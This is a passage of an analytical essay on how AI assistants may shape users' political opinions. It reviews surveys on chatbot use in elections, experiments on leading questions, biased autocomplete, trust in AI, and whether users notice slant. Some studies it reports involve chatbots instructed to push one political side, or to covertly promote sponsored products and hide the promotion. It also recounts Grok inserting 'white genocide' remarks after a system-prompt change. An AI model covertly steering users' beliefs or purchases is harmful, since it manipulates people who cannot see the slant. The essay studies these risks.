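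The argument that asking the question protects the user holds only if most of the political content people get from AI begins with their own question, and if choosing the question gives them real influence over the answer.

### How many people ask

The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults around the time of Britain's 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32 per cent had asked them for information directly relevant to their vote, which is equivalent to 13 per cent of all eligible voters.

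Estimates of how many Americans use chatbots for election information vary with the question asked. For caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters in May 2026 how they would learn about the candidates. Fifteen per cent said they were likely to use a chatbot, compared with 68 per cent for news articles and 62 per cent for Google. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported in October that 8 per cent of adults were using chatbots for this purpose. People often do less research than they plan to. The samples also differed, as Change Research found its respondents through online advertisements and text messages, while Pew, which ran the October survey, used a panel of randomly selected adults.

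*How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (Matsa, 2026) uses a Pew survey of 10,247 adults, conducted after the vote. Only 1 per cent named chatbots as their main source for the results, the same as for printed newspapers, compared with 29 per cent for television and 14 per cent for search engines. But an election result is a fact that television reports live, so these figures are weak evidence of where people go to think about politics. *Views on AI in elections* (Verasight, 2026) found that 56 per cent of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44 per cent do so at least occasionally.

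Roughly one American adult in twelve consulted a chatbot about the midterms, and many more ask one about politics now and then. The number could grow quickly. caucusai reports that the share of American voters who looked for political information online rose from 4 per cent in 1996 to 18 per cent in 2000 and 29 per cent in 2004.

According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76 per cent of the people who consulted chatbots about the election wanted candidates' positions, and 40 per cent, or about 3 per cent of all U.S. adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. The first two percentages come from 427 people, so each could be off by nearly six points.

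Another 71 per cent used chatbots to check something they had heard or read elsewhere. These users chose to ask, but the topic came from a newscast, a social media feed or a relative. Editors' power to set the agenda therefore extends to these conversations, and the assistant is often the last source users consult on a subject that somebody else raised.

### Undecided or already committed

If the people who ask have already made up their minds, a slanted answer will change few votes. The best available evidence is the Change Research survey, in which 9 per cent of voters who were undecided about the congressional election expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15 per cent of those voting Democratic and 17 per cent of those voting Republican. At those rates, if one voter in ten is undecided, about one in seventeen of the voters who expect to use a chatbot is undecided.

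Undecided voters were less likely to use any of the sources in the survey, including chatbots, probably because many of them pay little attention to politics. This supports the sceptics, though it isn't specific to chatbots. But caucusai thinks chatbots could decide close races, because their users are disproportionately young and Black, Hispanic or Asian, groups that have recently been among the easiest to persuade. Among voters under 35, 21 per cent expected to use a chatbot, compared with 8 per cent of those over 65. Both points can be true, since a young voter may name a party to a pollster but hold the preference loosely.

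A person can also be committed to a party and undecided about almost everything else on the ballot. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), several voters said they used chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. One voter in the article, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He usually votes Republican, but not for candidates in the Make America Great Again movement. A pollster might count him as committed, but he consulted ChatGPT because he had not decided how to vote.

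People seem to ask most about the choices on which they have the weakest opinions, and those opinions were the easiest to change in the experiments on search rankings and chatbots. A slanted answer about a presidential candidate would probably have little effect on Johnson, but one about a candidate for county office might be the only thing he reads about that person. The survey evidence doesn't show how common this is, because voters were asked about Congress as a whole.

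### Questions that lean

Users can slant a question by how they word it. A café owner might ask whether raising the minimum wage kills jobs, and a cleaner might ask about the benefits of a higher minimum wage. Each could get an accurate answer and come away a little surer of their existing view. Leung and Urminsky call this the narrow search effect and tested it in 21 studies with 9,906 people.

In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including nuclear energy, crime rates and bitcoin, and wrote down the search term they would use to learn more. A rater who did not know the purpose of the study judged which way each term leaned. The share of terms that leaned either way ranged from 9 per cent on crime to 34 per cent on the economic effects of coronavirus. People's terms tended to lean toward what they already believed, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24.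 Few people seem to do this on purpose. Participants in another study picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and only 8 per cent said they had worded the search to confirm their belief.

Next the researchers measured how much the wording matters. They randomly assigned 1,658 people to type one of two opposite terms into Google, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", so the groups should have held the same beliefs beforehand. Afterwards the groups differed on all six topics, by 0.29 standard deviations on crime and 1.39 on nuclear energy. The search term might have hinted at an answer, so the researchers showed another group identical results under different terms. Those people's beliefs did not differ, which means that the search results had caused the earlier differences.

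They then repeated the test with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Each of 774 people read its reply to one of two opposite queries. On gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, the two groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart, even though the replies mentioned the opposing view. The gap was larger than with Google on crime, smaller on nuclear energy and almost the same on gas prices. A single answer from the chatbot therefore did not protect users from the effect of a leaning question, but it was not clearly worse than a list of links.

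These gaps are larger than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers supplied the leaning questions and most people's own questions did not lean. One study measured each step from belief to question to new belief. It asked 751 people about the health effects of caffeine, then let some search in their own words and had the rest search for both benefits and risks. Each extra point of belief beforehand was associated with 0.64 extra points afterwards among people who used their own words, and 0.55 among those who searched for both benefits and risks. The researchers estimated that the direction of people's own search terms accounted for only about 7 per cent of the link between earlier and later beliefs, so people mostly kept their views for other reasons.

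The narrow search effect is real but modest, at least for search terms. A message to an assistant may reveal more than a search term, because people often write in full sentences and add details about themselves. In Törnberg and Schimmel's test, adding one sentence about the user's politics changed most models' answers.

Searching again did little to help users fix the problem themselves. When 130 people searched for caffeine's effects and half of them then searched again, the second search did not reduce the influence of their earlier beliefs, though a sample that small could miss a modest effect. Asking people beforehand to consider what the opposite search term might have shown them worked better, roughly halving the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks.

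Changing the answer shifted users' views without any effort from them. In the experiment most similar to using an AI assistant, 793 people wrote their own question about how age affects mental abilities and asked a chatbot. Without knowing it, they got one of two versions. One was instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced answer with several perspectives, both in about 250 words. People who got the balanced version ended up with a view of ageing about 0.4 standard deviations more positive than the others, and found the answer just as useful and relevant.

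Leung and Urminsky present this as a remedy, and a developer can add such an instruction far more easily than it can rebuild a search engine. But the result also counts against the idea that asking the question protects the user, because these people chose their own words and a hidden instruction still changed what they believed at the end. The experiment did not test whether the broad answer left them with more accurate beliefs, so a developer that broadened its answers would be making a choice about what people come to think, even if most would approve of it.

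The effect may be weaker in politics. Leung and Urminsky mostly chose subjects on which people are open to new information, and they expect broader answers to have less effect where people resist changing their minds. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might pick out material that reinforces a voter's existing lean: "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." However, the ordinary conversations that Hewitt and colleagues studied did not push the two parties further apart.

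### Answers that nobody asked for

A lot of AI-written text about politics reaches people who did not ask for it, including some who only wanted help with their writing. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues report two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short pieces about contested issues, such as the death penalty, while an AI tool offered to complete their sentences. The researchers had set the tool to favour one side. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved toward the tool's position, and most had not noticed that it was biased.

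The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. Warnings worked better for search engines, where Epstein and Robertson's banner cut the effect of slanted rankings by nearly half. This may be because readers can discount somebody else's web page, but people who accept a suggested sentence have made the argument themselves. The information in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift, which fits this account.

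The result extends an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society and shifted toward the view favored by the tool that helped them. In both projects the researchers chose the slant and measured attitudes soon after the writing, so neither shows that the writing tools people ordinarily use have changed anyone's politics. They do show that a tool's suggestions can influence people who weren't looking for an answer. A student who asks an assistant to tidy an essay on the minimum wage has chosen the topic and perhaps the conclusion, but may still pick up an argument from the edits.

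Far more people see the AI summaries that search engines print above their links than ask chatbots political questions. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) found that 60 per cent of adults surveyed in February 2026 ever read them, including 72 per cent of those under 30. Pew's *Americans and AI* (2026), which draws on the same survey, found that only 13 per cent used chatbots to get news. The 60 per cent covers searches of every kind, including recipes, and caucusai notes that nobody knows what share of political searches produces a summary. Even so, more than four times as many voters in caucusai's survey planned to learn about candidates from Google as from a chatbot.

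People who read an AI summary in their search results did ask a question, but they asked a search engine, which used to answer with a choice of sources. The links are still there, but people in Pew's analysis of Google searches opened them less often when a summary appeared. In a study by Xu and colleagues, one-sided summaries changed attitudes even when the page showed both sides.

Grok's replies on X reach people who asked nothing. One person asks whether a politician's post is true, and perhaps thousands read the answer. For those readers, Grok is much closer to a newspaper than to a private tutor, because they did not choose the subject and the question Grok answered may have been slanted.

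Users who ask a question don't always control the subject of the answer. In May 2025 Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Users noticed within hours because the off-topic remarks were absurd, so the episode is poor evidence that a developer could do this unnoticed. But it shows that an assistant keeps to the user's topic only because its developer set it up that way.

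Developers may also have assistants offer information before users ask for it. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Pulse, a feature that uses a person's past conversations to prepare morning updates. Someone who often asks about wages could then read about a wage bill without asking, much as a newspaper reader does. If features like this become common, assistants will differ less from editors.

### The topic and the answer

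Adam Johnson's conversation with ChatGPT about his ballot illustrates what a user does and doesn't control. He decided which races to discuss and described his own politics. ChatGPT said it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. He picked refugees and immigration, an issue on which he leans left.

ChatGPT divided the subject into border enforcement, illegal immigration, asylum, legal immigration and refugee resettlement. It listed the enforcement record of the Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito, but had little on the challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, because it had found less published material and avoided guessing at her positions. This was reasonable, but it left Johnson with a much fuller picture of one candidate than of the other. He had not chosen the five headings, the sources or the amount of attention each candidate received,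 and he had told ChatGPT that he only wanted to touch on the subject.

Choosing the topic protects users against agenda-setting, and in this respect assistants differ from editors and teachers. That choice gives much less protection against framing, because the assistant decides which considerations to raise, in what order and with how much certainty. Someone who asks whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment has limited the subject to employment, but the model and the pages it finds determine whether the reply mentions the research that found no job losses and how confident it sounds.

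The assistant may also change the question. Leung and Urminsky found that Microsoft's AI-powered Bing sometimes turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for the pros and cons of nuclear energy. This probably helped those users, but Bing did not do it consistently, and people who searched for the health effects of caffeine still formed beliefs that followed the wording of their searches. Google's AI Mode goes further and breaks one query into many searches. Users of an ordinary search engine choose the search terms and which pages to open, while users of an assistant often leave both choices to it.

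Users can ask an AI assistant for the strongest case against what they have just read, for the evidence behind one sentence, or for the whole reply again from a café owner's point of view. A newspaper editor will not rewrite the front page on request, and a teacher with thirty pupils can meet such requests only now and then. A user who makes them routinely may have more control over the account they get than the reader of any single newspaper.

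Asking again takes effort and some knowledge of the subject. Johnson could have asked why there was so little about Fetty Anderson, because the gap was obvious. But if the reply had left out a sixth aspect of immigration, he would have noticed only if he already knew about it. People who know the least have the most to gain from asking again, but they are also the least able to tell what is missing.

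Users therefore nearly always control the topic, but they control the answer only when they deliberately try to. It is unclear how many do, but developers could find out by counting in their own records how often users follow a political question with a request for the other side. If most people read only the first reply, the default answer, which the developer shapes, matters far more than the user's freedom to change it.

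## Trust and the human manner of assistants

A user who stops at the first reply still has to decide how much to believe it. The argument that assistants influence opinion unusually strongly assumes that people trust them to be impartial. Surveys measure how much people say they trust assistants, but only experiments can show whether that trust affects how much an argument persuades them.

### Teachers, journalists and machines in the polls

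Pollsters rarely ask about teachers, journalists and AI in the same question. An Irish poll did, as reported in Adworld's *Influencers, Politicians and AI Rank Lowest in Ipsos B&A Trust Index* (2025). The table compares it with a British poll, Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), and an American one by Gallup (2026). Neither of these asked about AI, though Gallup asked about large technology companies. All figures are percentages.

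| | Teachers or schools | News | AI or its makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2025: trust them to tell the truth | Teachers 87 | Journalists 51 | Artificial intelligence 29 |
| Britain, November 2025: trust them to tell the truth | Teachers 82 | Television newsreaders 45, journalists 26 | Not asked |
| United States, June 2026: a great deal or quite a lot of confidence | Public schools 27 | Newspapers 17, television news 14 | Large technology companies 20 |

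In Ireland, AI ranked well below journalists and a little above politicians, whom 23 per cent trusted. AI's score had been 24 per cent in Ipsos B&A's *Veracity Index 2024* (2024), the first to include it. The American figures are all lower, partly because it takes more to have "quite a lot" of confidence in an institution than to trust a person to tell the truth. A less demanding question produced a higher figure in Pew Research Center's *How Americans’ trust in information from news organizations and social media sites*, where 56 per cent of adults had at least some trust in information from national news organizations, down 11 points from March 2025.

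AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 Americans in July and August, found that only 9 per cent were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, while 49 per cent were not very confident or not at all confident. Low trust was not confined to AI. In the same poll, only 13 per cent had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in the federal government's information about elections and politics.

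Search engines seldom appear in these lists. In a 2012 Pew survey, 66 per cent of Americans who used search engines called them a fair and unbiased source of information. That is higher than the score of any news source or AI system in the table, but Pew asked a different question in a more trusting period. It is becoming hard to ask about search separately from AI. AP-NORC's question covered AI, chatbots and search results together, and in Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 19 per cent of people didn't know whether they had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week.

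### Low trust in AI, better marks for its answers

The Reuters Institute surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in the summer of 2025. On average, 29 per cent said they trusted ChatGPT, and more people trusted the news than ChatGPT in every country except Argentina. Yet 50 per cent of those who had seen AI-generated search answers trusted them, which suggests that people trust the answers AI gives them more than they trust AI in general.

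Much of the gap comes from who is answering. The 29 per cent who trusted ChatGPT are a share of everyone, including people who have never used it. Trust exceeded distrust by 12 points, so about 17 per cent distrusted it and more than half had no view. Among those with a view, about 63 per cent trusted it. Non-users also lower the general figures. About three-quarters of Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew Research Center that doubts about accuracy were a reason, so the people who do use them were probably less suspicious to begin with.

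People also judge a category more harshly than the examples of it that they know. Britons trust television newsreaders far more than journalists, although newsreaders mostly read out what journalists have written. Americans have little confidence in public schools, but Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*, based on a December 2025 poll, found that far more of them rated high school teachers' ethics positively than negatively. The phrase "artificial intelligence" may make people think of faked videos and lost jobs, even if an assistant has just helped them with a boiler or a tax form.

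Some of the apparent trust is also just satisfaction. People told the Reuters Institute that they trusted AI search answers because the answers were fast, drew on a lot of information and were "usually close to what I’m looking for", though many said they checked answers about health or politics elsewhere. Similarly, AP-NORC found that 46 per cent of Americans expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand, but only 22 per cent expected it to make it easier to know what is true about the government, and 20 per cent said it was easy to verify what AI tells them. About half of people who get news from chatbots told Pew that they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate.

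Neither figure settles whether people trust assistants on politics. The 50 per cent mostly reflects everyday searches, and the 9 per cent includes people who have hardly tried the technology. Both also record what people tell pollsters, which may differ from how they respond to a chatbot. In the persuasion experiments, chatbots moved Americans' opinions on immigration and the minimum wage by more than ten points, although half of Americans say they have little or no confidence in information from AI. Volunteers for online studies are probably more at ease with chatbots than the average voter, but that is unlikely to fully explain the result.

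### An impartial machine or a friendly one

Researchers have two main explanations for why people might believe an assistant more than its arguments deserve.

The machine heuristic, an idea that the communication scholar S. Shyam Sundar set out in 2008, is a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are accurate and have no hidden motives. When a trade union official says that a higher minimum wage eliminates few jobs, a café owner discounts the claim because the official is paid to make it. If a machine makes the same claim, the owner sees no obvious motive behind it and gives it more weight. On this account, people trust an assistant more because it has no salary, political party or temper.

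The other explanation is anthropomorphism. An assistant thanks the café owner for explaining her situation, remembers that she has six staff and never gets impatient, and she comes to feel that it is on her side. People tend to argue less with someone they like, and may accept advice from a well-meaning friend that they would question from a stranger. An assistant can have this effect even on people who don't believe it has a mind. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford had people use a computer tutor, a plain text program with no personality, and then rate it. People gave kinder ratings when they filled in the form on the same computer than when they used a different one, as though to spare its feelings.

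If users are polite to a friendly assistant, they will be slower to tell it that its answer was one-sided than they would be to criticize a list of search results.

The two explanations partly conflict. An assistant must appear to have sympathies to seem kind, but those sympathies can make it seem less impartial. If it tells the café owner how much it feels for struggling small businesses, she may like it more, but she also has reason to wonder whose side it takes on wages. A reply that reads like an encyclopedia entry avoids that suspicion but shows her no warmth. The conflict isn't total, since people trust doctors who are both kind and expert. Patience is compatible with either explanation, because a user can attribute it to goodwill or to the fact that a machine isn't short of time.

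Williams and Levitz suggest that people accept correction from an assistant because it isn't competing with them for status. This idea belongs with the first explanation, and it works only if users remember that they aren't talking to a person.

### Telling people that the source is an AI

If the machine heuristic were strong, people would trust a headline more when an AI had written it, at least compared with one from a news outlet they think is biased. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) expected this in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* They showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented Facebook posts, each with a news headline. The posts varied at random in outlet (Fox News, CBS News, MSNBC or a fictitious "AI News"), named author (a person, an AI or nobody) and political slant, among other features. Half the participants chose the more trustworthy post in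 each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read.

Participants had to choose one of two posts, so a source that made no difference would be chosen half the time. When choosing which post to trust, they picked posts from an outlet on their own side 64 per cent of the time, posts from AI News 41 per cent of the time, and posts from an outlet on the opposing side 40 per cent of the time. They therefore trusted AI News about as much as an opposing outlet, such as MSNBC for Republicans. The order was the same when they chose which post to read, at 58, 45 and 42 per cent. Naming a human author instead of an AI one raised the chance that people would trust a post by 11 percentage points.

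Zoizner and colleagues also expected AI's reputation for neutrality to matter more on abortion and immigration, where people most suspect journalists of bias, than on veterans or infrastructure. But the topic made no difference, and people's general attitude to AI didn't either. Even those who trusted the technology rated AI News as low as the other side's outlet.

The experiment was a suitable test of the impartiality premise, and its results counted against it. But AI News was an unknown name competing with three famous ones, and participants knew that it published stories without human involvement, the arrangement that earlier studies suggest people find least credible. In the Reuters Institute's survey, only 12 per cent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 43 per cent for news led by a person with some AI help and 62 per cent for news made entirely by people.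 Someone who opens ChatGPT, by contrast, has chosen a familiar product for a purpose of their own. The experiment also stopped at the headline, so it measured which source people would pick but not how the stories affect those who go on to read them.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are less persuaded by a message when they are told an AI wrote it. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far views moved or on how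 accurate people thought the message was.

The null result could reflect two effects that cancel out, if the same reader finds a machine more neutral and also a bit creepy. The policies tested were also ones few people feel strongly about. Still, the result held for Democrats and Republicans and for people with more and less experience of AI, so it is unlikely that the label swayed one group and put off another.

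In conversations, too, an AI seems to be about as persuasive whether people think it is an AI or a human. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Esther Boissin and colleagues had 955 people talk to a language model about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The model argued against the belief with facts. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. Both groups became less confident in their beliefs, with no significant difference between them.

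Participants who thought a human expert was correcting them gave way just as much, which counts against the idea that people give way to an assistant because it isn't a rival. Perhaps people give way because the conversation is private and polite, as a conversation with a person can also be.

Zoizner's result is compatible with the other two if the AI label mainly affects which source people choose. Some people avoid AI and never ask it about politics. Those who do ask have already accepted that the source is an AI, so whether it persuades them depends mostly on its arguments. A more specific warning can still matter, since DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people were harder to persuade once they heard that the chatbot was politically biased. "An AI wrote this" is much less helpful to readers because it doesn't tell them which direction of bias to correct for.

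### Whether warmth changes opinions

Boissin and colleagues also varied the model's manner, giving some participants a version with a human-like conversational tone and others a plainer one, and again found no significant difference. The experiment split 955 people among several conditions, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also concerned beliefs that evidence can contradict, and warmth might matter more for a question of values, such as whether better pay for cleaners is worth some lost jobs.

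The experiments on political questions also suggest that a human manner is not the main source of assistants' power to persuade. Flattery swayed views of ranked-choice voting less than slanted information did, and in the British persuasion trials, deep canvassing, which relies on empathy, was less persuasive than concentrating on facts.

All of these were single conversations, and nine minutes is too short to form a friendship. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Some typed, some spoke to a neutral voice and some to a more engaging one. Whichever version they had, people who used it more tended to end up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Since they chose how much to use it, the heavy use may have been more a result of these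 feelings than a cause. The trial measured wellbeing but not political opinions, so it can't show whether a month of friendly conversation would make anyone more likely to share an assistant's political lean.

My best reading of the evidence would be wrong if long relationships work differently from short chats.

Existing trials suggest that a human manner affects how much people like an assistant and how often they use it, but adds little to how persuasive any one answer is.

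How much people use an assistant also matters, because it can only influence those who consult it. In February 2026 about a quarter of American adults told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots daily. One in ten used them for emotional support and fewer for companionship. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 7 per cent of people, and 13 per cent of those aged 18 to 24, had used AI in the past week as something like a friend or adviser. Someone who first opened an assistant to talk about a divorce may later ask it about an election because they are used to talking to it. Warmth would then lead a person to read more political answers without making any of them more convincing.

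### The teacher and the newsreader

A teacher's standing depends on things an assistant mostly lacks. Pupils see the same teacher nearly every day for a year, see how they treat others, and can tell their parents if a lesson on the minimum wage turns into a political speech. The teacher also has a job and a reputation to lose. This probably explains much of why more than eight in ten people in Ireland and Britain trust teachers to tell the truth. But that trust varies by party. Ipsos found that 91 per cent of Labour supporters in Britain trusted teachers, compared with 66 per cent of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. In Gallup's December poll, Democrats were 40 points more likely than Republicans to rate high school teachers' ethics highly.

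Newsreaders are a closer comparison, because viewers feel they know someone who has never met them. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl called this one-sided friendship "para-social" in 1956. Assistants also reply, and remember what the user told them last week. But trust in newsreaders has fallen. The share of Britons who trusted them to tell the truth rose from 63 per cent in 1983 to 75 per cent, then dropped to 45 per cent in 2025. Ipsos moved from face-to-face to telephone interviews in 2020, which may explain some of the drop. Trust in newsreaders now varies by party even more than trust in teachers does, with 58 per cent of Labour supporters trusting newsreaders and 25 per cent of Reform supporters.

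The claim that people place special trust in assistants is overstated. People initially trust assistants much less than teachers and, in most countries that the Reuters Institute surveyed, less than the news. This low trust keeps some people from asking assistants questions, but it does little to protect those who do ask from being persuaded. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, readers' views shifted just as far when they knew that a machine had written the message.

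Affection for a familiar voice may never have changed as many opinions as people suppose. In February 1968 Walter Cronkite, the CBS newsreader whom many Americans considered the most trustworthy man on television, told viewers that the war in Vietnam was heading for a stalemate. In a poll the previous October, more Americans had already called sending troops a mistake than had defended it, though people still describe the broadcast as the moment the country turned against the war.

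## Whether users can see an assistant's slant

Before Cronkite gave his verdict on Vietnam, he told viewers that it would be "speculative, personal, subjective", so they knew whose opinion they were about to hear and could change the channel. An assistant's slant is unannounced, and its answers have no named author. Users could still allow for the slant, as people do with a partisan newspaper, but they first have to notice it and work out its direction. Even then, noticing it protects them only if it makes the answer less persuasive. People are far better at spotting a slant when they can compare two answers, and a warning beforehand seems to protect them more than noticing it themselves.

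### What the audience can inspect

In 1870 almost 90 per cent of the American city dailies that covered politics advertised which party they supported, a figure the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall cites in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. Most papers later dropped the label, but readers can still easily learn a paper's political line from its editorials, its endorsements and the criticism of rival editors. The line also changes slowly, so what readers learn about it stays accurate for years.

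A school's account of the minimum wage is in a textbook that any parent can borrow. Teachers' remarks in class usually leave no record, but thirty pupils hear them and can discuss them afterwards.

A page of search results shows alternatives, so even a searcher who doesn't suspect a slant can come across the other side's pages. Few people who hadn't been warned noticed the slanted rankings in Epstein and Robertson's experiments.

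An assistant's user sees a single answer, with no named author and no published reply from a rival, and a friend who asks the same question may get different wording. Hall thinks this opacity separates AI from earlier media. He adds that people treat an assistant as an adviser, which may leave them more open to its political cues than to a broadcaster's.

### What developers publish

Some developers disclose more about their aims than most newspapers do. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long rules for their models' behaviour, and few editors have written down in such detail how to handle a disputed question. Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude app, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the "white genocide" episode of May 2025. When Grok started praising Hitler within two months of that change, reporters could read the line xAI had just added about politically incorrect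 claims.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested their own models for political bias. According to Free Systems, each company asked its models a set of political questions and had a model score the answers. OpenAI distinguished five kinds of bias. Anthropic checked for even-handedness and released its code so that others could repeat the test.

Hall objects that the companies' own models decide what counts as biased. A model that has picked up a lean from its training text may not detect the same lean in an answer, and in Hall's research, models often rated slant differently from ordinary Americans. (Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, which competes with both companies, but says that work is unrelated.) Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, call the companies' tests proprietary and their methods opaque. That is too harsh on Anthropic, which released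 its code, but they are right that neither company asked people on each side of an issue what they thought of the answers.

Much remains private, including most of the training data, the instructions that companies give to human raters, and the prompts that other businesses write when they build on a model. Even with full disclosure, the rules would describe only how a model should behave, and the tests only how it behaves on average. Someone who has just read four paragraphs about the minimum wage could not tell from either whether those paragraphs left something out.

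### Two answers side by side

The best evidence that people can see slant comes from Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, who put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and removed the models' names from the answers. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then compared the answers in pairs, making 180,126 judgements.

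*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times as strong as that of Google's, which on average were indistinguishable from neutral.

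The Democrats' judgements are more convincing, because people rarely complain of bias in their own favour. Most of the questions were also about values, so people are unlikely to have mistaken inconvenient facts for slant. But there is no agreed neutral point from which to measure slant, and Hall accepts that a wrong answer can seem neutral and a right one can seem slanted.

The comparison gave people help that they don't have in ordinary use. One model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote that the United States should abolish the death penalty because it allows no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder. Read alone, it is a reasonable short case, but even someone who has never thought about the subject would notice the gap when reading it next to an answer that covers both points. A reader with only one answer has to think of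 what else it might have included. The researchers had also asked people to look for slant, which few users do when they want information.

Comparing two assistants doesn't reveal an argument that both leave out. Nearly all the models in the study leaned the same way, so someone who tries ChatGPT and then Claude may get much the same selection of facts twice, unlike someone who reads a left-wing paper and then a right-wing one.

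Slant is easier to see when a model answers mirror-image requests. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, asking them to argue for and against each. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed harms at length and blamed them on churches, traditions and teachings. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and blamed the harms on extremist movements, certain countries' laws and patriarchal readings of the texts. A user who saw only one of these replies would probably find it sensible.

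Phan and colleagues had a model score how evenly each system treated the two requests in a pair, with 100 per cent meaning no visible asymmetry. GPT-5.5 scored 38 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5 per cent. The exact figures are open to question, partly because GPT-5.5 was also the judge and partly because people can disagree about which subjects are mirror images. Islam and Christianity, for example, are not opposites in the way that socialism and capitalism are. Still, few users would make both requests, so few would see the pattern.

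### One answer alone

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice slant during a conversation. They assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them it might be biased. Participants asked it about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. Participants also drew up a city budget, and PsyPost reported that Democrats who had talked to a conservative chatbot cut education funding.

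Afterwards, 54 per cent of the people who had used a slanted version said it was probably or definitely biased. That figure may overstate how many noticed the slant, because Fisher and colleagues left out the answers of people who used the neutral version. If half of those users also suspected bias, 54 per cent would be little better than guessing. The study also counted a general suspicion of bias as a correct answer, so it is unclear whether people knew which way the chatbot leaned.

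People had little information that could reveal an assistant's slant. In about four-fifths of the conversations on obscure subjects, the participant began by asking what the subject was, so few could have known what a fuller answer would include. In the budget task, all three versions used much the same persuasive techniques but stressed different considerations, with the conservative one emphasizing security and the liberal one fairness.

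*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the search page put these near the top, people chose them 22.4 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When the chatbot was instructed to promote them, people chose them 61.2 per cent of the time, but only 22.3 per cent of its users reported any bias. When it was also instructed to hide the promotion, the share reporting bias fell to 14.6 per cent.

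Among users who suspected that the openly persuasive chatbot was steering them, 80 per cent of the books they named as promoted had in fact been promoted. This may not hold for politics, because most people care more about an election than a novel, and committed partisans are probably more alert than shoppers.

### What an answer leaves out

A stated opinion gives the reader something to disagree with. One person who rated answers for Stray and colleagues complained that Claude, discussing birthright citizenship, had called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". If Claude had dropped the phrase but kept the same selection of arguments, the answer might have leaned nearly as strongly, but the rater would have had no phrase to quote as evidence of the slant.

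The participants' comments on omissions depended on what they already knew. One disliked an answer about diversity programmes because it discussed women and ignored other groups. Another praised Gemini's answer on the minimum wage for pointing out that an increase could also hurt people. They had not considered this, so they would not have noticed if Gemini had left it out.

Any short answer leaves out most of what could be said, so one omission is weak evidence of slant. Better evidence comes from a pattern across many answers. Suppose an even-handed assistant puts the left's best argument first in half of its political answers, and a slanted one does so in 60 per cent of them. It would take about a hundred answers to distinguish that difference clearly from chance. A researcher can collect that many in an afternoon, but someone who asked one political question a week would need about two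 years, and by then the developer would have replaced the model, probably more than once.

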